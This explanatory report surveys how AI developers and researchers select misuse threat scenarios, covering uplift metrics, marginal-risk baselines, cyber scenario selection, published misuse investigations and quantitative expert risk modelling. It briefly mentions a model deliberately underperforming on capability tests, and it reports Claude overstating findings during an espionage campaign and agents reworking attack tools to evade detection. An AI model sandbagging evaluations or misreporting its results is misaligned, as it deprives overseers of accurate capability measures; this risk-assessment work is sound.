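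A proxy can mislead even when the model passes it without cheating. Gekker and colleagues describe a test of whether a model can discover new security flaws, in which the model receives a flawed program and must exploit the flaw to reach hidden text. If the program was in the training data, the model may remember the answer. If the flaw is known but was not in the training data, a model with internet access can look it up. In both cases, the test overstates the model's ability to discover flaws. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from looking up the answer, but it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online, and so the test may understate what an attacker could do with the model.

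After the tests, someone has to judge whether the steps the model does not help with would still stop the actor. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, in which case a model that supplies information makes the attack only slightly easier. A later section covers trials on this question. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, makes the judgement and can ask for a deep dive. It may also conclude that no further action is needed if the automated scores stay below their thresholds. If the automated tests are a poor proxy, the inquiry could therefore end before any outside expert has looked at the model.

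### Getting the model's best performance

As Goldstein and Sastry warned, a low score may only mean that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, so OpenAI tries to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. It removes refusals and uses the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also try training it further, because an attacker could do so.

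Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world, since someone may later build a better scaffold. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's policy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or else assume a cautious upper bound on its capabilities.

This uncertainty weakens the strict rule. Someone who drops scenarios after failed tests should at least have to report how hard the testers tried.

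### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose that a share *p*₀ of people complete a task with the baseline tools, and a share *p*₁ complete it when they also have the AI system. The system's uplift is the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. These two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders, as in this invented example about a harmless stand-in for a fraud:

| Invented figures | Beginners | Professionals |
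| --- | --- | --- |
| Success without the AI system | 2% | 60% |
| Success with the AI system | 8% | 75% |
| Uplift as a difference | 6 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Uplift as a ratio | 4 | 1.25 |
| People who attempt the fraud | 10,000 | 100 |
| Extra successful frauds | 600 | 15 |

An analyst could truthfully report that the system quadruples beginners' success rate, or that it helps professionals more than twice as much as beginners. To calculate the number of extra frauds, the analyst has to multiply the difference between the success rates with and without the system by the number of people who try. The ratio of those rates is also unstable when the baseline is low. If one beginner in 100 succeeds without the system and three succeed with it, the ratio is 3, but two lucky participants could account for the whole increase. If nobody succeeds without the system, the ratio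 is undefined.

The difference in success rates is only part of the risk. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm from a success, then the marginal risk is *n*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀*h*₀, where the subscript 1 means with the AI system and 0 means without it. An uplift experiment estimates only *p*₁ and *p*₀, and only for its participants. A model could raise *p* a great deal in the laboratory but do little damage because nobody who wants to cause harm uses it. It could also leave *p* unchanged and do a lot of damage because each attempt takes so little money or effort that *n* rises a hundredfold.

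### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. For such a model, the baseline is closed models or older technology. Their six steps bring in the actors and defences that a capability test leaves out. They worked through two cases, given here as they stood in February 2024:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
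| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, from individuals to states, find flaws faster | Individuals or groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. What risk exists without open models? | Attackers have long had automated tools | Image-editing software and earlier AI tools already caused harm |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
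| 4. What evidence is there of marginal risk? | No known case of successful malicious use of open models | Many real cases, and the models make it much easier for non-experts |
| 5. How easily can society defend against the new risk? | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on ordinary devices |
| 6. What are the uncertainties and assumptions? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Existing models will stay in circulation whatever future ones do |

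They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. The framework can therefore be used both to dismiss worries and to direct attention to a harm that falls far below the thresholds for catastrophe in the developers' safety frameworks.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that these six did not demonstrate an increased risk by themselves.

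Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the framework. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it cannot settle whether to release the model. It also does not cover "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought of. thezvi criticises OpenAI for the same omission. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated unknown unknowns as a separate category of threat, but under the second, OpenAI revises the framework once such a danger becomes known.

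### The choice of baseline

OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares models with the tools available in 2021, but other companies chose different baselines. According to the taxonomy report discussed in the previous section, part of the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Microsoft compared its models with the tools then available, including models with downloadable weights, and Meta counted other frontier models among the existing tools.

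Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2 per cent of novices succeed at some task with the tools of 2021, 10 per cent with the best rival model now available, and 11 per cent with a new model. The new model's uplift is nine percentage points against the fixed baseline and one point against the moving one. Both figures are correct. A government can use the first to judge how far AI has changed the danger, while a company deciding whether to withhold the new model can use the second to judge how much that would achieve.

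The moving baseline is a problem because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, then add up to a large one, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If the rules allow each new model to raise the risk by 10 per cent over the last, and every model does, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was, without any rule being broken. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by taking it in smaller steps, and that ten companies that each add 1 per cent a month together add about 10 per cent a month.

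A fixed baseline prevents this, but the Frontier Model Forum says it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against less careful rivals, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. The disadvantage can be substantial. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

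A company can use one baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous and another to decide how strongly to guard it. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to rivals' models in some similar way.

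Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this comparison reliably. A company may struggle to assess its own model, let alone a rival's, and rivals keep some safeguards confidential. Even an accurate comparison could be misleading, because two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. They also find the practice odd by the standards of other industries. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

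The fixed baseline is better for choosing scenarios, because a danger that has grown a great deal through small increases deserves study regardless of who caused them. The moving baseline is more useful for deciding what to do about one model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommended that they do so. Publishing figures for both baselines would be better still.

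### How Google DeepMind chose its cyber scenarios

The most detailed public account of selecting threat models this way concerns cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) wanted tests that would help defenders decide what to protect. They argued that the main danger from AI was a collapse in the cost of attacks, which would make work that once took experts months cheap enough for many more attackers. To track those costs, they proposed a basket of typical cyberattacks, like the fixed basket of goods whose price statisticians follow to measure inflation.

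To fill it, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and involving actors from over 20 countries. The attempts ranged from researching target organisations to making fraudulent emails more persuasive. They also used a public database of significant cyber incidents and detailed reconstructions of break-ins by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant.

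They then kept only the attack types that were frequent in real incidents, capable of serious damage, and likely to benefit from AI, particularly where human skill or time had been the limit. This left seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks through software flaws that defenders don't yet know about.

Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take a lot of time or money and that AI might shorten or make cheaper. They divided each attack into seven standard stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and used the Mandiant material to list possible bottlenecks. To check the list, they chose 13 very damaging or potentially damaging attacks since 2010 and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. Each expert took two cases and estimated how many working days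 and how much money each stage would take if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. A second expert reviewed each case or estimated it separately.

The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost. Preparing the means of attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and averaged about 36 per cent of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged about 19 per cent. The team then picked 50 challenges from Pattern Labs that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The challenges were unpublished, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

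This procedure can reveal strengths that evaluators would miss if they picked whichever tests were available. Rodriguez and colleagues observed that existing evaluations covered the exploitation of software flaws much more than stages such as avoiding detection. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, was strongest in operational security, which includes avoiding detection. It succeeded at 40 per cent of the challenges in that area and at about 6 per cent of those on exploitation.

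The estimates are less reliable than their precision implies. For the last stage of an attack, the average cost was $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 included and $16,500 without it. The imagined attacker was also a professional at Google. A beginner would get stuck in different places, so a model might remove the beginner's main obstacle without helping with anything on the list. The choice of scenarios also did not rest on measured capability alone. The candidates came from records of past misuse and were narrowed down by severity, and the third criterion required a judgement about what AI would be good at. Selecting for frequency also makes attacks that have never happened less likely to be chosen, including any that only AI would make possible.

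### Old results and safety margins

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, and in March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model needed no step-by-step human help to discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. The models came from different companies and took different tests, but anyone who had excluded autonomous attacks from a list of threats in 2025 because current models failed at them would soon have had to add them again. The judgment of Kapoor and colleagues on automated searches for flaws is out of date for the same reason. They assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, and that assumption now needs fresh evidence.

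The usual response is to leave a safety margin by acting before a model demonstrably crosses the dangerous threshold. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing at the threshold and within some distance of it, so that testers can see when a model is getting close. A margin also allows for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. Rodriguez and colleagues, for instance, gave their model 30 commands per challenge, and a patient attacker would allow many more.

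Companies have acted on this principle. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in 2025, while it was still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI was pausing work on Astra because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI confirmed that the model had them on 1 September, more than three weeks later.

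Adding a margin fixes the most serious weakness of the capability-first approach, but it means giving up the strict rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on a danger they had not yet confirmed, because tests came close to confirming it. The wider the margin, the more it depends on a forecast of what the next model will do. Tests can inform that forecast by recording how fast scores have risen, but how wide the margin should be also depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how much harm a late start would allow.

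## Starting from misuse that has been observed

In April 2026, an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were fake, with messages written by Claude. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 users exchanged messages with more than 4,700 of these fake profiles, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio hired real people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

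A capability test would probably not have flagged this operation. Chatbots have been able to flirt for years, and the studio used no new technique, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The investigation showed that somebody wanted to do this, had found a way to make money from it, and had organised it on a large scale.

The best reason to start from observed misuse is that it provides evidence of intent. No laboratory can measure how many people will try to misuse a model, but a record of cases at least shows that some do, and which of the model's many abilities criminals think are worth paying for. Testers listing the dangers of fluent conversation would probably have thought of romance fraud, but they might not have thought of the humans hired to reassure suspicious customers.

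Observed misuse also has a moral claim to attention because its victims already exist. Users of those apps were paying to talk to software, while the victims of a future weapon are hypothetical. No dating scam will come near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so someone who ranks scenarios only by their worst outcome can put off dealing with harms of this size forever.

Observed misuse also gives defenders feedback on their safeguards. In one case, Anthropic banned an operator who returned within days, so it learned that the ban was not enough. Defenders can't get this feedback on a safeguard against an attack that no one has tried.

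### How a case gets into the record

A case comes to light when someone notices the attacker or the victim. AI developers are well placed to notice attackers because their software flags suspicious requests, and investigators then examine the account and search for others linked to it. One of Anthropic's investigations began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a biology grant application. Although the request had already been blocked, investigators looked further because the content was worrying and the work was to take place at a military institute. Such a case becomes public only if software flags it, an investigator decides to follow up, and the company is willing to publish it. Anthropic says it chose its published cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical.

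Security companies more often learn of misuse from victims who notice a break-in and call for help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) drew on both kinds of evidence, using Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and activity on Google's own Gemini models, as well as separate research. Investigators record a break-in as AI misuse only if the attackers left some sign of using AI.

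To report on misuse, journalists need a victim who will talk or a fake that people can see. Incident databases mostly depend on their reporting. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, but its editors work from published reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news articles automatically. An event that no reporter covered will usually appear in neither database.

Starting from observed misuse affects which dangers look common. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, analysed about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Few required much skill. People mostly used widely available tools to imitate others, fake evidence or produce content in bulk, usually to sway opinion, defraud someone or make money. Anyone choosing scenarios from that collection would have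 put fake voices and images near the top.

Two years later, cyber operations come first in Anthropic's report, partly because models had become far better at hacking and partly because the evidence comes from a different source. A fake picture has to be seen to work, so reporters see it too, but normally only the company that runs the model can see a hacker's request for help with a program.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

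Anthropic found the best-known case by monitoring accounts. In November 2025, it disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. People picked the targets and approved a few important steps, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work, or presented public information as secret.

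Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given them almost nothing to check. A company that reports an intrusion normally publishes indicators of compromise, the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders search their own systems for the same attacker. Anthropic published none, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting these models to do work that nobody else could get them to do. Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the attack's speed. It had reported thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

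The criticism was justified. Nobody outside the company could verify the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and it is unclear what the percentage measures, since one decision about whom to attack may matter more than a thousand routine scans. A company can have decent reasons to withhold details, such as protecting victims or an ongoing investigation, but readers then have to trust claims they cannot check.

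Anthropic has partly addressed this in later publications. Its September 2026 report lists internet addresses and domains from several operations, which defenders can look for. These belong to other attackers, so they cannot confirm the 2025 figures. Anthropic also says that the method of the 2025 campaign has since spread to every class of cyber actor it investigated, helped by attack software that anyone can download. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google has seen the same sort of software used against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. The claim that AI agents can carry out much of an intrusion now rests on reports from more than one company about more than one case.

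### What Anthropic found in 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas of harm: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). The actors include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives.

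Distillation differs from the other cases because its most direct victim is Anthropic. The company argues that its safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on Claude's answers, so copying could spread dangerous abilities without the protections. This is reasonable, but a company that compiles its own list of harms is also likely to notice harms to itself.

Nearly all the actors used models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. Only one case, a distillation case, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos classes. Safeguards may partly explain this. Anthropic watched researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, give up on Fable and switch to an older Claude and a competitor's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. But the public also had no access to some of the strongest models, and Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse of the more capable classes.

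The cyber cases are most relevant to the actor, the part of a threat model that Zhang found assessors leaving implicit. One Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations and researched unknown software flaws around the clock. A single French-speaking activist used stolen access to Claude to take about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. An analyst who assumes that only a state could target dozens of organisations would therefore leave out many of the people now doing so.

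How much Claude added is harder to establish. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. In one, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That is fast, but unlike an experiment, the case has no comparison group to show how long the same criminals would have taken without Claude.

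### Biology, where intent is hard to see

Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence that its platform may have been misused for biological weapons development. It describes five cases involving working scientists in places where it does not offer its models, but does not name the countries or institutions. The research was dual-use, meaning the same results could help develop a treatment or a weapon. Several projects had state support. In one case, Claude gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, because filters had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weaker models. In another, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

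Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Misuse requires intent, so it isn't clear that the five cases are misuse. The main advantage of observed cases is therefore weakest in the field where most developers see the gravest danger. Anthropic says that openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated people. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed that their work was basic or defensive. An investigator who read every message such a scientist sent would have found no hostile intent.

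The company takes the cases only as evidence that state-linked groups doing significant dual-use research go to some trouble to use Claude, not as a sign of an imminent biological threat. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversary states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without that figure, a reader of the five case studies could easily assume they were typical.

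### The same world from other companies' windows

OpenAI's recent reports cover a different mix of misuse. Its February 2026 collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, consists of scams, a case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence operations. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, covers two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

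The Russian case shows what account monitoring can reveal. Operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own original research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A test of how persuasively a model writes propaganda would not have revealed the updates or the human researchers.

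Google's reports focus mainly on hacking and describe rapid change. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware with AI built into it. A year later, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. Otto writes that the system compared widely used software before and after security updates to identify the flaw each update fixed, then attacked automatically. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or state. Data on a server the attackers used pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

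Microsoft and Anthropic have described parts of the same operation. In July 2026, Microsoft published an investigation of a scheme that used hotel wifi to steal data and infect guests' devices. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using that method and drew on its own records to describe how the group used Claude. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and, if so, rebuilt the tools until they were no longer detected. Neither Microsoft's information about the scheme nor Anthropic's information about the accounts would be enough on its own to complete a threat model.

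OpenAI's and Google's reports are good evidence that a type of AI misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because each company publishes what its investigators are in a position to find. Someone who treated OpenAI's October report as a sample of AI misuse would conclude that the main danger was propaganda, while someone who read only Google's would conclude that it was hacking.

### What stays out of sight

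Each developer sees only its own users, and attackers often use several models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its hired workers, and a third model for pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the instructions but would not normally see any videos made from them.

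Anthropic usually does not see the requests people send to other developers' models, but it saw some by accident. It found that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage to judge whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. The customer believed that a Moonshot model was doing the work.

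Models that people download and run on their own machines are harder still to observe, because no company holds a log of the conversations. Google learned that its automated attackers had used such models as well as commercial ones only because investigators found the attackers' system. A careful fraudster who uses a model on a home computer to write emails leaves no comparable trace. Evidence that most known misuse involves the big commercial models may therefore only reflect which models are monitored.

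Skilled attackers are also better at avoiding detection, so records of observed misuse underrepresent them. Suppose that 1,000 petty fraudsters and 20 professional spies misuse a model, and that its developer catches 30 per cent of the fraudsters and 5 per cent of the spies. The record will contain 300 fraudsters and one spy, a ratio of 300 to 1, when the true ratio is 50 to 1. An analyst who ranked threats by counting cases would underestimate the number of spies relative to fraudsters by a factor of six. Nobody has the real detection rates needed to correct such a count.

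The record of observed misuse gives almost no reassurance about rare catastrophes. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in early 2024, so the series is less than three years old. If an AI-assisted catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, three years would pass without one about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). At 1 per cent a year, the chance of having seen one would take 69 years to reach a half. Researchers who studied such a scenario only after a recorded case would be starting after the disaster. Near misses and suspicious preparations can give earlier evidence, so Anthropic's biological cases matter despite their ambiguity.

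A newer difficulty is that cases of AI misuse may become too common to be informative. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said we can now assume that every threat actor uses AI in some way. If he is right, nearly all attacks will soon involve AI. Counting them will then be little help in deciding which scenarios deserve special attention, and analysts will have to return to the question of what the AI added.

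### How observed cases have changed threat models

Companies often say that they improve their defences after each case, but they seldom publish how their threat model changed. Anthropic's discussion of biology is the clearest exception. It had designed its biological filter mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. Two of the five cases involved experts working on new toxins and related compounds, and the filter let most of their work through, as its designers had intended. No filter could reliably tell from such technical requests whether the researcher wanted to make a medicine or a poison. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, which shifted its attention from the content of a request to the identity and institution of the person making it.

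Recorded misuse has also influenced testing, most directly at Google DeepMind, which drew on thousands of logged attempts to choose its cyberattack scenarios. Recorded misuse has had a much less visible effect on the lists in the frontier safety frameworks. Cyber operations lead Anthropic's account of observed misuse, yet its scaling policy has no separate threshold for them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework but has continued to expose influence operations.

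The companies can defend this as a division of labour, in which investigators deal with current abuse and the frameworks cover future catastrophes. This works only if someone is responsible for noticing when current abuse begins to turn into catastrophe. Cases such as Anthropic's, of students with fifty targets, and Google's, of attackers who no longer needed a person at the keyboard, should prompt that check.

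## Starting from estimated risk: scenario models and expert forecasts

A safety team with money for one more project might have to choose between studying romance fraud, which already has thousands of victims, and studying a biological attack that may never happen. Choosing by recorded misuse favours the fraud, while choosing by worst outcome favours the attack. To weigh one against the other, the team needs a common unit, usually expected harm per year, which combines probability and damage as Anthropic's calculations do.

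Other fields have long handled rare disasters this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying). *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes that it require the same for the most severe AI risks.

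Numerical estimates also help experts find where they disagree. Two analysts may both call a risk "significant" without realizing that one means a one-in-ten chance and the other one in a thousand. If they estimate each step separately, they might find that they agree about how many criminals would try and disagree only about how many would succeed, so researchers would know which experiment to run. Numerical predictions can also be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, someone has to explain the error.

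### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a research organisation, which published its method in December 2025. They complain that frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and never measure the risk itself, so that nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. Their alternative has six steps:

1. choose a set of representative scenarios;
2. break each one down into factors that an expert can estimate;
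3. estimate those factors for attackers who get no real help from AI;
4. pick test results that can serve as evidence of what AI adds;
5. ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given test result;
6. combine the estimates into a figure for the whole scenario, with its uncertainty.

The expected annual harm from a scenario is *N* × *a* × *p* × *D*, where *N* is the number of actors, *a* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from a success. Both terms of the earlier formula for marginal risk have this form, except that Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into *N* and *a*, because AI can tempt new people into crime and can also let existing criminals work faster. Invented figures show how the factors combine:

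| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $50 million | about $104 million |

Each factor rises by only a fifth, but the expected damage more than doubles. An uplift experiment on the same attack would have shown a one-percentage-point increase in the success rate, which seems small.

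### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, target and method. They take the actors from a five-level RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They take the targets from official lists of critical sectors, and the methods from the seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues drew from Google's records. Together these give 560 combinations.

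Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cut the candidate scenarios to nine. They favoured attacks that have been common and dropped unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They then kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, and removed near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state conducting espionage. The researchers included two pairs that differ only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

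Researchers therefore make estimates only after most of the selection is done. They first filter combinations by history and expected capability, much as Google DeepMind did, and make no estimates for those that fail. Because they choose scenarios where they expect AI to help, a finding that AI helps in most of them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

### One scenario worked through

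In one of the nine, a criminal group attacks a small or medium-sized business with ransomware, locking its files and threatening to publish stolen copies unless it pays. The group is at the third level of the RAND scale, roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million to spend on an operation.

The attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so *p* is itself a product, in which each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked. Murray and colleagues published their estimates for three of the steps without AI:

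| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running hostile software on the victim's machines | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting valuable files | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives about 32 per cent for these three steps together. Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 per cent and the high figures about 77 per cent, a twentyfold spread that does not yet include estimates of the number of criminals or the size of the ransom. Murray and colleagues warn that the source material for each of the three estimates is weak.

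The team combines the ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, because simply multiplying the extremes would ignore how unlikely it is that all three steps have their lowest values at once. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and records the result. The results show how likely different totals are.

The factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Here the estimates depend on an AI model's test scores and change when a score changes. Murray and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such networks to set thresholds in terms of harm. A regulator would decide how much expected damage to tolerate, work out each modelled scenario's share of it, and then find what safeguards would keep a model below that figure. This is more direct than a threshold such as OpenAI's,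 which describes an ability. But the limit for each scenario depends heavily on the share assigned to it. If the regulator tolerates $1 billion of ransomware damage and thinks that this scenario represents 5 per cent of it, the limit is $50 million. If the true share is 2 per cent, the limit should be $20 million, but the regulator couldn't detect the mistake from the network.

### How the experts produce their estimates

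No data link a model's test score to the number of companies that criminals will rob, so estimates of what AI adds to the risk have to come from judgement. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down estimates with reasons. The group then discusses the widest disagreements. In this study, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, led the discussion. Everyone then estimates again in private, without having to change their figures or agree with the others, and the organisers combine these second estimates.

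For each factor, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then states how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Starting with the extremes is a way to reduce overconfidence. Experts might estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group is to succeed at a particular step if a certain task is the hardest that the group's model can reliably solve.

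The work is slow because each expert must give 50 sets of estimates per round for the ransomware scenario, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of model ability. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce the estimates in the roles of five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values.

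Averaging over a group reduces error only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If the errors of any two of *n* equally reliable experts have a correlation of *ρ*, the group's average is about as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A correlation that high wouldn't be surprising among people who read the same threat reports and start from the same baseline figures, and discussion could raise it further. Five roles played by a single language model are probably equivalent to even fewer independent experts, or 1.1 if the correlation is 0.9. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and that a second round of simulated estimates brought no real improvement.

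Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would catch bad figures. In a scenario with twelve probabilities, they falsified the three for the steps in the table above, along with the reasoning behind each, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. They raised the best guess for the first step from 50 to 85 per cent and for the second from 70 to 90, and cut the third from 90 to 25. The reviewer objected to all three and correctly identified whether each was too high or too low.

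This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and three numbers. The team had also warned him that some values might be false, which would make anybody read more carefully. The published record covers only the falsified values, so it does not show how many genuine ones he would have rejected. His reaction to the first false value suggests some anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, because he called 85 per cent a little high and proposed 60, still above the team's original 50. A reviewer who agrees with the original estimate may also share the team's error.

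### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Murray and colleagues also estimated the damage if AI could do every task in the two sets of hacking tests they used, and found it would be significantly higher than with the October 2025 systems. That second case matters more now because of what OpenAI reported about Astra in September 2026.

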